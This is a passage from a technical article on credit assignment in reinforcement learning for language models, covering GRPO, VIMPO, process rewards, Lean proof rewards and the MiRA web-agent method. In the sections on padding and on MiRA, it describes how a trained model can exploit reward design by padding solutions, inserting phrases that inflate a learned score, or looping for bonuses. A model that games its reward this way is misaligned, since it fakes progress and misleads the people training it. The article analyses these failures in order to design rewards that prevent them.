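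The formula holds for the best policy, but training starts from a different one. If the model begins as a copy of the reference, all the log ratios are zero, so the advantages carry no information. The sum then pushes every token of a response equally, as GRPO does. Differences between tokens appear only as the model moves away from the reference, and the early differences are not guaranteed to be right. Kang and colleagues report that VIMPO outperformed GRPO on four maths benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter model. When they reversed 25% of the rewards, both methods got worse, but VIMPO still did better.

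The gains reported so far for TPPO, GenAC, OPPO and VIMPO are mostly in maths, on models of 9 billion parameters or fewer. Each team chose its own baselines and training data, so the methods can't be ranked by their scores.

### How uniform credit can still favour good tokens

In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a reason why GRPO works better than its uniform credit would suggest. They measured the probability of every token before and after single GRPO updates. Nearly half of the tokens moved in the opposite direction from what the reward would predict, becoming less likely in correct responses or more likely in wrong ones. The share of tokens that became more likely was about the same in correct and wrong responses.

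This happens because all the tokens share the network's parameters, so an update meant for one token also changes others. The effect is strongest between two occurrences of the same token when the model gave both a low probability. In a simplified calculation that considers only the network's last layer, the influence is proportional to (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are those two probabilities. This factor is 0.49 when both probabilities are 0.3 and 0.01 when both are 0.9.

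To test this, the researchers left selected tokens out of an update and compared a given token's probability with its probability after a full update. Randomly chosen tokens had helped the given token about half the time, as expected by chance, while uncertain occurrences of the same token had helped it about 75% of the time.

According to the hypothesis, the pushes cancel where correct and wrong responses agree. In the group with four correct responses out of ten, a phrase that occurs once in every response gets a net push of 4 × 1.22 − 6 × 0.82, which is zero apart from rounding. A step that occurs in three correct responses and one wrong one gets 3 × 1.22 − 0.82 = 2.84. Comparing responses within the group thus serves part of a critic's function by identifying what the successful responses have in common.

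Cheng and colleagues found further support by sampling continuations. In both correct and wrong responses, tokens that GRPO made more likely led to success more often than tokens it made less likely. Training only on correct responses mostly reinforced formatting and stock phrases, because there were no wrong responses to cancel those updates. Training improved when they kept all responses to a prompt in the same update and balanced the numbers of correct and wrong ones.

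This accounts for some credit assignment without a critic, but it depends on steps recurring across responses. If a mistake occurs in only one response and the model later corrects it, no failed response contains the same mistake, so it keeps its undeserved positive credit. Such one-off steps become more common as responses get longer, and an accurate critic would help most with them.

### Three ways to score a step

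A process reward scores the intermediate steps directly, and people can provide the scores. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had annotators mark the steps of maths solutions as right or wrong, then trained a model to predict the marks. Human annotation is expensive, and a correct step isn't necessarily useful.

Sampled continuations can replace the annotators. A program has a model finish the solution many times from the end of each step and counts how often the answer is right. The fraction of right answers is a noisy estimate of the partial response's value. If the true chance of a right answer is 0.5, an estimate from 16 continuations has a standard error of 0.125, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.18. Using 128 continuations per estimate reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.06 but takes eight times as much computation.

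In 2024 Amrith Setlur and colleagues argued that the reward for a step should measure progress, meaning how much the step changes the chance of success. They measured that chance with a separate model, called a prover, instead of the model in training. A very strong prover can solve the problem from almost any starting point, and a very weak one can't solve it from any. Both produce the flat regions described earlier, where the chance of success doesn't show whether a step helped.

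### Padding, and why paying for change limits it

Suppose a judge scores each step from 0 to 1 for how correct it looks, and the model's reward is the sum of these scores, plus 1 for a correct answer. A solution with five sound steps at 0.9 each and a correct answer gets 5.5. Ten safe steps at 0.9 each that restate the question and never reach an answer get 9. A model trained on this reward learns to pad its solutions for the same reason that the simulated bicycle learned to ride in loops.

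Rewarding the change in the chance of success removes this incentive, because rises and falls cancel as they do in potential-based shaping. Restating a known fact leaves the chance at 0.7 and earns nothing. Making a mistake on purpose and then correcting it earns −0.5 and then +0.5.

The protection has limits. Padding is neither rewarded nor penalized, so the reward doesn't train a model that already pads to stop. The learned score can also be wrong. If the words "let me check this" raise the predicted chance from 0.7 to 0.8 without improving the solution, the model gains 0.1, although it can't be rewarded for the same rise twice. The reward calculation must also replace the last prediction with the actual outcome. Otherwise a wrong answer that looks 90% likely to be right keeps a bonus of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, much like the agent that died in lava next to the goal.

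Shan and colleagues make a related argument for using critics rather than process rewards. A critic used as a baseline doesn't change the average update, even when it is inaccurate. Adding a process reward to the outcome reward changes what the model is trained to maximise, so the model can learn to exploit errors in the process reward.

### Theorem proving in Lean

Formal proofs avoid one source of error, because a program can check each step. Lean is a proof assistant, in which a proof consists of commands called tactics. If a proof fails, Lean reports where the errors are. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turned these reports into process rewards:

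1. If the whole proof succeeds, every tactic scores 1.
2. If it fails, each tactic before the first error gets one fixed score, and the faulty tactic and all later ones get another.
3. The program subtracts the share of successful proofs in the group from each score and adds the result to the GRPO advantage of the tactic's first token.

Suppose the two scores for failed proofs are 0.5 and 0, and a quarter of the group's proofs succeed. A valid tactic in a failed proof then receives +0.25, and every tactic from the first error on receives −0.25.

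Kim and Yun started from two 7-billion-parameter models that could already write Lean proofs. With 64 attempts per problem, the better model solved 59.2% of MiniF2F's 244 test problems, up from 56.7%, or about six more problems. On ProofNet, a harder set, it rose from 17.2% to 18.6% with 32 attempts but stayed at about 19% with 64. The other model gained 0.6 to 1.4 points in each comparison. In most settings, training on the tactic scores also beat training on the outcome alone.

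The method does not keep the guarantee of the shaping theorem. Kim and Yun call it a "discrete approximation" of potential-based shaping, where the potential is the probability that the proof so far can be completed. With a real potential, the first error would lower the potential to zero and later tactics would earn nothing, but this method penalises each later tactic again. More importantly, Lean rules out rewards for invalid tactics, but a valid tactic earns its score even if it brings the proof no closer to completion, so the scores don't cancel along the way. The training objective averages over the length of the proof, which weakens the incentive to pad but doesn't remove it, because short tactics receive more bonuses per token.

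### Web agents with subgoals

A language model that operates websites has no proof checker, but its tasks often break down into recognisable stages. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) describes MiRA, a training method from Google DeepMind. The researchers had found that agents, including large commercial models, most often failed by getting stuck midway and repeating the same actions.

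In MiRA, Gemini 2.5 Pro divides each task into subgoals, such as finding a repository and clicking its "clone" button. A checker then marks when a successful attempt completed each one. If three subgoals divide a nine-step attempt at steps 2 and 4, the progress labels are 0.33 at step 2, 0.67 at step 4 and 1 at step 9, with even rises in between. A second critic learns to predict these labels. The agent's reward is

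r + α[P(s′) − P(s)]

where P is the predicted progress and α sets the size of the bonus. Unlike an undiscounted chance of success, P keeps rising when the agent is certain to succeed but still has several pages to go. It therefore restores some of the distance information that the flat landscape lacks.

The subgoals were a useful guide to success but not a requirement for it. In a validation set, a randomly chosen successful attempt had completed a larger share of its subgoals than a randomly chosen failed one about 84% of the time. But only 60% of successful attempts completed every subgoal, because the agent sometimes succeeded another way. A reward that required every subgoal would have penalised the other 40%.

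Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, completed 43.0% of about 160 web tasks after training with MiRA, 35.1% after training with WebRL, an earlier reinforcement-learning method, and 30.9% after imitating demonstrations. The lead over WebRL is about a dozen tasks, so chance could account for part of it. MiRA did much better on the software-development site (56.7% compared with 43.3%) and no better on maps.

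MiRA rewards changes in estimated progress, which removes most of the reward for going in circles, but it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either. Its formula leaves out the discount factor. If the agent's returns use γ = 0.99 and α is 1, moving to a page with 0.3 more progress and back again still yields 0.3 − 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.003. The progress critic also keeps learning during training, so it can score the same page higher on a later visit. And because P does not return to 0 at the end, a failed attempt that looks 80% complete keeps its bonus.

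Wang, Gooding and colleagues acknowledge that they don't follow classical potential-based shaping, but claim that the bonus doesn't bias the best policy. The shaping theorem doesn't support that claim. They note that a separate critic, trained only on final success, provides the baseline, but the bonus still enters the returns that train the agent. Multiplying P(s′) by γ, freezing the progress critic during each round of training and setting P to 0 at the end of each episode would restore the guarantee within each round. Comparing that version with the published one would show whether the missing guarantee does any harm in practice.
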